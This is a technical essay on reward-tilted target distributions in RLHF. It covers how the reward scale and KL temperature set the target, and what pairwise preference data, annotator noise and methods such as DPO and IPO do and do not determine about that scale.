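# Reward scale and temperature in reward-tilted target distributions

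## How a reward score becomes a target distribution

A reward-tilted target distribution is a probability distribution over the responses a language model could give to a prompt. Its probabilities come from multiplying the probability an existing model assigns to each response by exp(reward score / temperature), then rescaling the products so that they sum to one. This shifts probability from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones. The resulting distribution is the exact optimum of the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

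The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it through control theory, where Todorov and Kappen arrived at it independently in the 2000s, and through maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered it.

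Anyone who builds a reward-tilted target distribution has to decide how far the scores should change the original model. The size of that change depends on the scale of the scores and the temperature only through their ratio.

### Responses, scores and the penalty

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses y. The reference model, π_ref, is the language model before the fine-tuning in question. The policy, π, is the model being trained, and it usually starts as a copy of the reference model.

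A reward score r(y) is a number that rates a response y. It can come from a program that checks answers, or from a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four candidate texts at a time and asked which was best. They then fitted a network so that the chosen text tended to get the highest score. They had asked for absolute ratings in early experiments, but people found it hard to give consistent ones. The final reward model's scores were therefore inferred from people's choices.

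The obvious use of a score is to train the policy until its average score is as high as possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this objective has a degenerate solution, a model that gives the one top-scoring response every time. They call the problem distribution collapse. A better reward would not cure it, they argue, since even if one response truly is the best, we would not want a model that can produce nothing else. (They grant that for translation or summarisation there is a case for caring only about the single best output.)

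The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the usual measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. In words: draw responses from P, and average the logarithm of how many times more probable each is under P than under Q. The result is zero if the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Practitioners often say "KL distance", though Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, warns that it is not a distance in the mathematical sense.

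KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response 10% of the time and a policy always gives it. Then KL(policy, π_ref) is log 10, about 2.3 nats, but KL(π_ref, policy) is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to responses that the reference model produces 90% of the time. When a policy is trained toward a target distribution, KL(policy, target) is called reverse KL, and it is large when the policy puts probability where the target has little. KL(target, policy) is called forward KL, and it is large when the policy gives too little probability to responses that are likely under the target.

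The penalised objective, for one prompt, is

E[r] − β KL(policy, π_ref),

where E[r] is the average score of the policy's responses and β is a positive coefficient, the temperature. Ziegler and colleagues had three reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. And in their style tasks it carried part of the task itself: people judged only the style of a continuation, and the pull towards the reference model had to supply coherence and topic. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty of this kind. There are dissenters. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, mentions recent work that would drop it for models that reason at length, on the ground that it is needlessly conservative there.

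### Deriving the tilt

Which policy maximises this objective? Leave aside for now whether any network could represent it, and let π be any distribution at all. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under one sum:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Take out a factor of −β, which turns r(y) into −r(y)/β inside the bracket:

−β Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

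Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move into the denominator of the other logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so they do not form a distribution. Let Z be their sum, and divide each by Z:

p_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This p_β is the exponential tilt of the reference model. Substituting Z · p_β(y) for the denominator and separating out the logarithm of Z gives

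E[r] − β KL(policy, π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(policy, p_β).

The policy appears only in the KL divergence in the last term, which is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments are identical. So the tilt is the objective's only maximiser, and the maximum value is β log Z. This requires Z to be finite, which holds whenever the scores have an upper bound.

Dymetman stresses that the identity holds for every distribution, not only the optimum. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same task as matching the target distribution, even within a restricted class of policies, such as those a given network can represent. The policy in that class with the highest penalised reward is the one with the lowest reverse KL to the tilt. This divergence measures how far the policy still is from the tilt, while the KL penalty measures how far it has moved from the reference model.

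*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses reward minus penalty to compare training methods, because this differs from the negative, rescaled divergence to the optimal policy only by a constant. We can therefore tell which of two policies is closer to the tilted distribution without knowing the normalizing constant Z.

A second route to the formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes, is shorter and perhaps more intuitive. Require the probabilities to sum to one, differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, and set the result to zero. At the optimum, the quantity

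r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

must then be the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. Solving for π(y) gives the tilt again.

### Four responses

If a prompt has four possible responses, the reference model might give them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the least likely response has the highest score. At temperature β = 1, the multipliers are 1, e, e² and e³, or about 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.40, 0.82, 1.48 and 2.01, which sum to Z = 4.70. Dividing each product by Z gives the tilted distribution.

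| Response | Reference probability | Score | Tilt at β = 10 | Tilt at β = 1 | Tilt at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | under 0.001 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.31 | under 0.001 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.43 | over 0.999 |

At β = 10 the target is almost the same as the reference model. The average score rises from 1.0 to 1.1, and the divergence from the reference model is about 0.005 nats. At β = 1 the order of the probabilities has reversed, but all four responses still have non-negligible probability. The average score is 2.08 and the divergence is 0.54 nats. At β = 0.1 nearly all the probability is on D.

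The example also lets us check the derivation. At β = 1, a policy that stays at the reference model has an average score of 1.0 and no penalty, so its objective is 1.0. A policy that always answers D scores 3 but has a penalty of log 10, so its objective is 0.70. The tilt's objective is log 4.70, or 1.55. The two policies fall short of this by 0.55 and 0.85, which are exactly their reverse KL divergences from the tilt. At this temperature, staying at the reference model is therefore better than always giving the best answer, but this ranking depends on β. At β = 0.1, the always-D policy has an objective of 2.77, while the reference model's is still 1.0.

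*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states that as β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model supports. The tilt only multiplies existing probabilities, so if the reference model gave D a probability of zero, it would remain zero at any temperature.

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real model, because there are far too many possible responses to sum over. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Engineers therefore train a policy towards the tilt even though they already have a formula for it, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues made an approximate, small-scale comparison between trained policies and the tilt, using a 124-million-parameter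 model and, as the reward, the output of a classifier that rates how positive a text is. They drew a large number of continuations from the reference model and reweighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate what the tilt would score. After training on two million continuations, their policies scored well below the estimate at the same divergence from the reference model, though more training closed most of the gap. They could only make the comparison fairly close to the reference model, because further out high-reward text is so rare that they could not draw enough samples to find it.

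### What changes the target and what does not

For any two responses y and y′, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities under the tilt:

p_β(y) / p_β(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] · exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

The scores enter only through a difference, and the difference enters only after division by β. Two invariances follow.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the target distribution unchanged. If the four scores were 100, 101, 102 and 103, every product in the calculation and Z would grow by the same factor, which cancels when each product is divided by Z. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since the tilt compares only responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a term that depends on the prompt alone, and equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy. A zero or negative score therefore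 has no special meaning here.

The other invariance concerns the unit. Multiply all scores by a positive number a, and the objective becomes

E[a·r] − β KL(policy, π_ref) = a · ( E[r] − (β/a) KL(policy, π_ref) ).

The factor a in front does not affect which policy is best, so multiplying the scores by a is the same as dividing the temperature by a. If the four scores are 0, 10, 20 and 30 and β = 1, the target puts over 99.9% of its probability on D, as it did with the original scores at β = 0.1. The tenfold change of unit leaves every comparison between responses the same, but the target goes from spreading its probability over four responses to putting almost all of it on D.

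Unlike varying the additive constant, varying the scaling factor between prompts changes the target distributions. Doubling the scores for one prompt sharpens the target for that prompt alone, just as halving its temperature would.

The tilt depends on the gaps between scores, measured in units of β, and not just on the order of the responses. Raising D's score from 3 to 6 at β = 1 leaves the ranking unchanged but increases D's share from 43% to 94%. A gap of one β multiplies the odds between two responses by e, about 2.7, and a gap of three β multiplies them by about 20. The temperature is therefore easiest to read as the score gap that multiplies the odds by e. KL divergence is a pure number and the reward has whatever unit the reward model produced, so β is in points of score per nat, and a value such as β = 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing the reward scale.

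Repeated training can also change the tilt, even if the reward scale and β stay fixed. Some pipelines train for a while, reset the reference model to the resulting policy, and train again. If each round reached its optimum with the same scores, it would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) once more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds at temperature β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would therefore take the four-response model to the last column of the table. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's scores but not for the true reward they stood in for. The true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a single lower temperature, so two procedures with the same target distribution can produce different models. The paper looks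 for an explanation in the training dynamics.

Published settings are easy to misread because papers use the same symbols for different quantities. When β is the coefficient of the penalty, a lower β gives a sharper target, and the tilt strength λ = 1/β multiplies the score in the exponent. But *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* uses β for the inverse, so a higher β gives a sharper target, and Lambert in places uses λ for the penalty coefficient. "Temperature" can also mean the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are when it generates text. Ziegler and colleagues used both kinds of temperature, and for their style tasks they built a sampling temperature of 0.7 into the reference model.

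### Is there a right amount of tilt?

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as a Bayesian update. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution that describes belief before the evidence, multiplies it by how probable the evidence would be under each possibility, and rescales the result to give the posterior. In their interpretation, π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence that the reward supplies, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, which RLHF approximates. They argue that the KL penalty belongs in the objective because it turns a search for the best response into the approximation of a distribution. The interpretation also lets them separate two decisions that the language of reward maximisation blurs, which distribution to aim for and how to approximate it.

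The probability of the evidence fixes the strength of a true Bayesian update, so there is no strength to choose. The same would be true of the tilt only if exp(r/β) were such a probability, up to a constant factor. Korbak and colleagues do not derive a value for β. They set it to 1 in their proof and note that any other value can be absorbed into r, which is the scale invariance again. They acknowledge that their view offers "limited guidance" on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, which include β.

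We can't choose r/β from the derivation either, because it applies to any scores and any temperature. Each of the three tilts in the table is the unique optimum of its own objective, so optimality is not a reason to prefer one to another. Someone who prefers the middle column to the last needs a reason based on where the scores came from, what the reference model is good for, or how the finished model will be used. This leaves open what, if anything, makes one value of r/β correct.

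## What preference data do and do not fix about a reward

The data behind the scores are the most obvious thing that could make one value of r/β correct. If people's judgements fixed the reward scale, an engineer would only have to choose the temperature. The model behind most reward training does fix a unit for the reward, contrary to the common view that preferences reveal a reward only up to an affine transformation (a change of unit and zero point). But that unit measures something other than how much better one response is than another.

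### The unit in the Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores by assuming that people prefer y to y′ with probability

p = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. It equals one half when the scores are equal and climbs towards one as the gap grows. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). The logistic function always rises, so we can also run it backwards:

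r(y) − r(y′) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

When two responses have the same score, people split evenly between them. With a gap of 1 between the scores, 73% choose the higher-scoring response, and with a gap of 2, 88% do. Enough preference data therefore fix the unit of the scores, because doubling every score would predict different choices, and the data would refute that prediction.

Preference data determine a reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, note that pairwise data can identify only differences between rewards, so practitioners either impose a normalisation or interpret the scores only as comparisons. Not knowing these constants does no harm here, because they don't change the tilted distribution.

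All this assumes that we know p for enough pairs to link every response to every other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical dataset compares each response with just one other, once, so the reward model has to estimate the probabilities from similar texts. They prove that a suitable neural network converges to the true score differences as comparisons accumulate, but their error bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it gets worse as people approach agreement. If 100 people label one pair, for example, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.23 when p is 73% and about 1.0 when p is 99%. The data therefore give the least precise estimates for large gaps, which affect the tilt most.

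### A measure of consistency

Why should people's choices follow the logistic function at all? Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response and picks whichever total is higher, and the difference between two such biases follows the standard logistic distribution. "Standard" is where the unit comes in, since it sets the spread of the noise to one. If the spread is s instead, the probability becomes

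p = σ( (u(y) − u(y′)) / s ),

where u is the utility. The data determine u/s and nothing finer. Sun and colleagues remark that such noise constants can be absorbed into the utilities, which is harmless for predicting choices but not for building a tilt. The fitted score r is utility divided by noise. It is larger if the responses differ more in quality, and also if annotators choose more consistently, and no number of choices can separate the two.

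Suppose two answers to a medical question differ only in an obvious typo, and 98% of people prefer the clean one. The Bradley-Terry model then gives a reward gap of 3.9. Two other answers differ in a drug dose, and one of the doses is dangerous. Four in five annotators miss this and guess, so only 60% prefer the safe answer, and the gap is 0.4. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the clean answer by 49 and the odds of the safe answer by 1.5. Both gaps correctly measure how reliably people choose, but someone who reads them as importance would conclude that the typo matters more than the dangerous dose.

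Economists encountered this problem decades before language models existed to fine-tune. In a logit model of discrete choice, each option has a utility that is a weighted sum of its attributes plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is logistic, so with two options this is the Bradley-Terry model. Multiplying all the weights and the noise by the same positive number doesn't change anyone's choice. Econometricians therefore fix the variance of the noise by convention, usually at π²/6, and estimate each weight multiplied by an unknown scale parameter that shrinks as the noise grows.

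Suppose commuters in one city have fitted weights of −0.04 per minute of travel and −0.20 per dollar of fare, and those in another city have −0.08 and −0.40. We can't conclude that the second group minds both time and money twice as much, because they may just choose more predictably. We can compare the ratio of the weights, since the scale parameter cancels from it, and in both cities a minute is worth 20 cents. In the tilt, the scale doesn't cancel from r/β, because r depends on the annotators' noise level and β is a setting that an engineer picked.

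### Five annotators instead of one

The way a team processes its labels can change the reward scale even if the annotators' views stay the same. Suppose two responses have a score gap of 1, so that each annotator independently picks the better one with probability 0.731. If the team records individual votes, the fitted gap is 1, and at β = 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of the better response by e, or about 2.7.

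Now suppose that the team asks five annotators about every pair and keeps only the majority verdict, a common-sense way of cleaning up labels. The majority is right if at least three of the five are. Writing q for 1 − p, this has probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴q + 10p³q² ≈ 0.875.

The labels favour the better response 87.5% of the time, so the reward model fits a gap of log(0.875/0.125), about 1.95. At the same β, the odds factor is now 7.0.

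| Recorded label | Better response wins | Fitted gap | Odds factor at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 73.1% | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Majority of 3 | 82.2% | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| Majority of 5 | 87.5% | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| Majority of 11 | 95.2% | 2.99 | 20 |

In this example, people's preferences and the quality of the responses stayed the same. The team could compensate for this pair by raising β to 1.95. But under majority-of-five labels, an original gap of 2 more than doubles to 4.25, and for very large gaps the multiplier approaches 3. Majority voting multiplies large gaps by more than small ones, so it isn't an affine transformation, and no single temperature undoes it.

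### When the noise level is unknown

The Bradley-Terry unit depends on the assumption that everyone's noise has the same known spread. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, drop it. They work with simulated robots rather than language models, but their theorem applies to anything that people can compare. Annotator k has a reliability α_k and prefers y to y′ with probability

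σ( α_k · ( r(y) − r(y′) ) ).

An annotator with a large positive α_k is consistent, one with α_k = 0 guesses, and one with a negative α_k systematically picks the worse option.

The theorem has two conditions. Chains of comparisons, made by annotators whose reliability isn't zero, must link all the items. Chains of shared work must also link these annotators, where two of them share work if both labelled the same pair and its two scores differ. Then any two explanations that give the same probabilities for every observed comparison, (r, α) and (r′, α′), satisfy

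r′ = a·r + b and α′_k = α_k / a

for some constant b and some a other than zero.

The logistic function is one-to-one, so if two explanations give the same probabilities, α_k times each score difference must be the same in both. For any one annotator, the second set of score differences is therefore a fixed multiple of the first. Two annotators who labelled the same pair must share that multiple, because the pair has the same score difference for both, and chains of annotators with pairs in common extend it to everyone. Adding up differences along a chain of comparisons gives r′ = a·r + b for every item. Conversely, any such change leaves every product unchanged when each α_k is divided by a, so no further data of this kind could rule it out.

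If we don't assume a noise level, preference data determine the reward only up to an affine transformation, as in the common view, except that the scale factor a can also be negative. Data from mostly reliable annotators and one who reverses their preferences would look the same if all the scores were negated and the reliable and reversed annotators swapped roles. Hosseini and colleagues use the majority to choose between these interpretations, starting training with all scores at zero and equal trust in every annotator so that the larger group sets the initial direction. This found the correct orientation in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, but never with one reliable annotator and three adversaries.

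The team sets the scale factor *a* by convention, dividing every annotator's reliability by the largest one. This measures reward in units of the most reliable annotator's noise. If the team hires someone more consistent, every gap between reward scores grows.

For language models the comparisons usually stay within a prompt, so b can differ from prompt to prompt. The multiplier a also differs unless each annotator is equally reliable on all prompts. That seems unlikely, since people who are consistent about poems may be close to guessing about tax law. A model that assumes unit noise everywhere will then compress scores on prompts that are hard to judge and stretch them on prompts that are easy, which weakens the tilt on the former and strengthens it on the latter. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent reliability to future work. In Sun and colleagues' model of randomly sampled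 responses, the share of correct labels on a prompt depends only on the product of annotator ability and the spread of response quality, so a high share could reflect sharp annotators or just very unequal responses.

Hosseini and colleagues also observe that many standard methods treat all annotators alike. Suppose we fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to a crowd in which half the annotators have reliability 3 and the other half guess. If A beats B by a true gap of 1, the crowd prefers A 72.6% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 0.98. If B also beats C by a true gap of 1, the true gap between A and C is 2. But the crowd's preference for A over C can't exceed 75%, because half the annotators are guessing. Fitting that pair alone gives a gap of 1.09, while the other two fitted gaps add up to 1.95. No set of scores reproduces all three probabilities, and the compromise reached in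 training depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

### Orders and lotteries

We could trust the data even less and believe only the ranking, in which case any monotone transformation of the scores is as good as any other. Sun and colleagues argue that the ranking is enough in practice, because a reward model is meant to find good responses and only has to put them in the right order to do so. As an alternative to Bradley-Terry training, they suggest training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, and using its logit as the score.

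The argument that only the order of the scores matters holds when we draw several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. It does not hold for the KL-penalised objective, because the tilt also depends on the gaps between scores. Targets built from ranks alone avoid this dependence, but they have a drawback that a later section discusses.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each kind of data. It shows that noisy comparisons reveal the relative sizes of reward differences (cardinal information), while noiseless comparisons reveal only the order. A perfectly consistent annotator therefore tells us less about the sizes of these differences than one who sometimes errs, because the error rate is the only thing in the data that varies with them.

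In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found another way to measure the sizes of differences in utility, which uses preferences between lotteries and doesn't require people to make mistakes. The worst response is assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any other response is the probability p at which a person would be indifferent between getting that response for certain and a gamble that yields the best response with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the person's choices satisfy a few consistency axioms, the resulting function predicts all their choices between lotteries. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so the utilities assigned to the worst and best responses are arbitrary, but fixing them determines all the others.

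The claim that utility has no natural unit applies to von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are inferred from choices between lotteries. Bradley-Terry scores are inferred from how often people prefer one response to another, so the two need not agree. In the medical example, few people would accept a gamble on the dangerous dose to avoid a typo, so lotteries would assign the larger gap to the dangerous dose, while choice frequencies assign it the smaller one. Lotteries would correct the ratios between gaps, but they would not determine how many nats of divergence from the reference model a unit of utility is worth, which the tilt also requires.

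### When everyone agrees

If every annotator prefers y to y′, then p = 1 and the score gap implied by the data, log(p / (1 − p)), is infinite, so no finite pair of scores fits exactly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects the target distribution. The tilt multiplies the odds of y over y′ by exp(gap/β), which is infinite whatever β is, so y′ gets a probability of zero however heavily β weights the KL penalty.

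Small samples of annotators are often unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of people prefer y, three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it about half the time. With only one label per pair, every observed frequency is 0 or 1.

Ordinary reward models still produce finite scores. Azar and colleagues put this down to underfitting: training stops, or regularisation intervenes, before the scores reach the values that would fit the data best. They regard this as crucial to getting a policy that stays near the reference model. It also means that the reward scale depends on the details of training. To see how, let the score gap g for one unanimous pair be the only quantity that we train. The loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), and its slope pushes g upward with force 1/(1 + e^g), which weakens but never reaches zero. Starting from g = 0 and taking small steps, after training time t (the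 number of steps times their size) the gap satisfies

g + e^g = 1 + t.

The gap g is 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. The odds factor at β = 1 is e^g, so it grows almost in proportion to training time, from about 9 to 96 to 994. Regularisation stops this growth. If we add a penalty of c·g²/2 to the loss, the gap settles at 1.6 for c = 0.1 and at 3.4 for c = 0.01. Label noise also limits the gap, with a best-fitting value of log 9, or 2.2, if one label in ten is wrong and 4.6 if one in a hundred is wrong.

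A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of pairs, so these numbers won't carry over, but the same mechanism applies whenever the network can rank all its training pairs correctly. Hosseini and colleagues encountered it with annotators rather than responses. The estimated reliability of a consistent annotator could grow without bound during training, so they had to pass it through a function that levels off. In their simulations, noise also acted as a multiplier. When they made an adversarial annotator's errors less systematic, the estimated reliability shrank in proportion. A method that fixes every annotator's reliability at one would have to change the rewards instead.

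Azar and colleagues mainly criticise direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. DPO skips the reward model and solves the tilt formula for the score, which gives r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant for the prompt. It puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and training adjusts the policy directly. If the scores stayed finite because a separate reward model underfit the data, DPO removes that protection. In a toy problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair, Azar and colleagues trained policies for 18,000 steps. DPO ended up always giving the top response at every temperature they tried. In further cases, DPO training reduced the probability of a response to zero when that response had never won.

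### A bounded score, and the replies to it

The alternative that Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimisation or IPO, replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself. A response's score is its win rate, the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison. The target is again a tilt:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( win rate of y / β ).

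Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so using them as the reward can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β). With two equally likely responses, one of which everyone prefers, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, since a response drawn against itself counts as half a win. The preferred response gets 62% of the target at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so the temperature still affects the target when preferences are unanimous. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adopts IPO for this reason, describing DPO's implicit reward as unbounded and able to overwhelm the KL term.

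A win rate comes closer than a Bradley-Terry score to having a natural unit, because it has natural endpoints, but annotator noise still affects it. In the two-response case, the gap between win rates is p − 1/2, so switching from single votes to majorities of five raises it from 0.23 to 0.38. That is a smaller change than the near-doubling of the Bradley-Terry gap, and the gap between win rates can't exceed 0.5.

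A response's win rate also depends on which opponents it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes IPO because the formula for its optimum separates the sampling strategy μ from the reference model, and a change in either one moves the target. If we dilute μ until 80% of the opponents are gibberish that both responses always beat, the gap between their win rates falls from 0.23 to 0.05, and the tilt at a given β almost disappears. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues let the policy being trained supply the opponents, so each response's win rate changes as the policy does. Training settles at a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is its own best reply in a game where each player is scored on how often it is preferred, minus a KL penalty.

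Other replies concern the way IPO trains. Its loss pushes the log-odds of the winner over the loser, relative to the reference model, toward 1/(2β) for every labelled pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this margin can be too small to put the responses in the right order. At β = 0.5 the margin is 1. If the reference model gives the worse response ten times the probability of the better one, a difference of 2.3 in log-odds, then a policy with zero loss still favours the worse response by a factor of 3.7. One can argue that a penalty for leaving the reference model should do exactly this, and I don't see how to settle that without first deciding how strong the tilt should be. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different problem. The loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities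 of two responses, so both can drift far from the reference model together, a weakness DPO shares.

### Asking how strong a preference is

IPO's margin is the same whether the annotator found the choice obvious or almost arbitrary. If each pair had several labels, the average margin would be smaller when annotators disagreed, but most pairs have only one label. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) raises a similar objection to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability of a preference but not its strength. Several groups have therefore tried to collect data on preference strength as well.

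A direct way to learn how strong a preference is is to ask the annotator. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators rated the strength of each preference on a short numerical scale, and the paper compares two ways of using the rating m. One subtracts m from the score gap inside the loss, so that a strong preference counts as satisfied only when the gap is large. This treats one step on the annotators' scale as one unit of log-odds, a choice justified only by convenience. The other multiplies the loss by m, as if the comparison had occurred m times. This method worked better, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses it to train a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Multiplying the loss by m also changes the reward scale. If 73% of annotators prefer y with strength 3 and the rest prefer y′ with strength 1, the weighted odds are three times the original ones, and the fitted gap rises from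 1 to 2.1.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces unbounded scores with a reward model that outputs a probability for each of a finite set of ratings. Labels of good, normal or bad anchor regions of the rating scale. The scores then have meaning beyond comparing responses, so one can set a threshold for an acceptable response. The number of nats per rating point is still a matter of convention.

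*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) infers preference strength from response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Response times also depend on the person and the difficulty of the task, so the method compares them only within groups, such as the choices of a single annotator. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger score gaps. It adds an artificial item fixed at zero to keep every winner's score above its loser's. For a group with one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In synthetic tests with known true utilities, the method matched Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% as much data.

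Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking the gaps is enough to determine utility up to a linear transformation, which is about what lotteries would provide. To measure success, they introduce a statistic designed to be unaffected by a change of unit, the correlation between true and predicted distances over random pairs. Doubling all the scores of a reward model with a perfect result would therefore leave that result unchanged but square every odds factor in the tilt.

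## When the tilt is a Bayesian update and when it is not

Annotators' choices don't settle how far a reward score should move the reference model. A true Bayesian update leaves no such strength to choose, so if training on a reward is one, r/β has one correct value. The argument goes like this:

1. The tilt is a prior, π_ref(y), times a factor, exp(r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one.
2. In a Bayesian update, the factor is the probability of some evidence E given y, up to a constant.
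3. So exp(r(y)/β) is P(E | y), up to a constant.
4. So r(y)/β is log P(E | y) plus a constant, and log-probabilities come in nats, which leaves no unit to choose.

Step 1 is algebra and holds for any scores. Step 2 is Bayes' theorem. Step 4 follows from step 3 because the constant cancels from the tilt. But step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, which show only that a tilt and an update have the same form. A formula can have that form without being based on any evidence.

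### An event for every temperature

A coin toss can make step 3 true for any bounded scores and any temperature. Suppose each response y has a coin that lands heads with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score. If we draw responses from the reference model, toss each one's coin, and keep only the responses whose coins land heads, the kept responses follow the tilt exactly.

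For the four responses A, B, C and D, with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, the coins at β = 1 land heads 5%, 14%, 37% and 100% of the time. At β = 0.1, D's coin still always lands heads, but C's does so about once in 22,000 tosses and A's about once in ten trillion. Both tilts are valid posteriors, but they condition on different events, and we needed β to build the coins. So calling the tilt a posterior doesn't help us choose the temperature unless we can describe the evidence without mentioning r or β.

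The coins give one kind of rescaling a clear meaning. If E has probability P(E | y), then n independent observations of it have probability P(E | y)ⁿ. Dividing the temperature by n is therefore equivalent to updating on n independent observations of E, which is an error if we observed E only once.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used a version of this trick under the name *control as inference*. They treat optimality as an event O and stipulate that a response is optimal with probability exp(r(y)), which requires scores of zero or below. Korbak and colleagues use it in their proof, where they condition π_ref on O and obtain the tilt at β = 1 from Bayes' theorem. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then O is the event that the text is inoffensive. But if r(y) is a rating from −10 to 0, O has no meaning beyond the formula, and a team that moves to a scale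 from −100 to 0 has changed what "optimal" means without noticing. Control as inference lets researchers apply the algorithms of probabilistic inference to reward problems, but it can't calibrate the reward because it assumes the reward is already calibrated.

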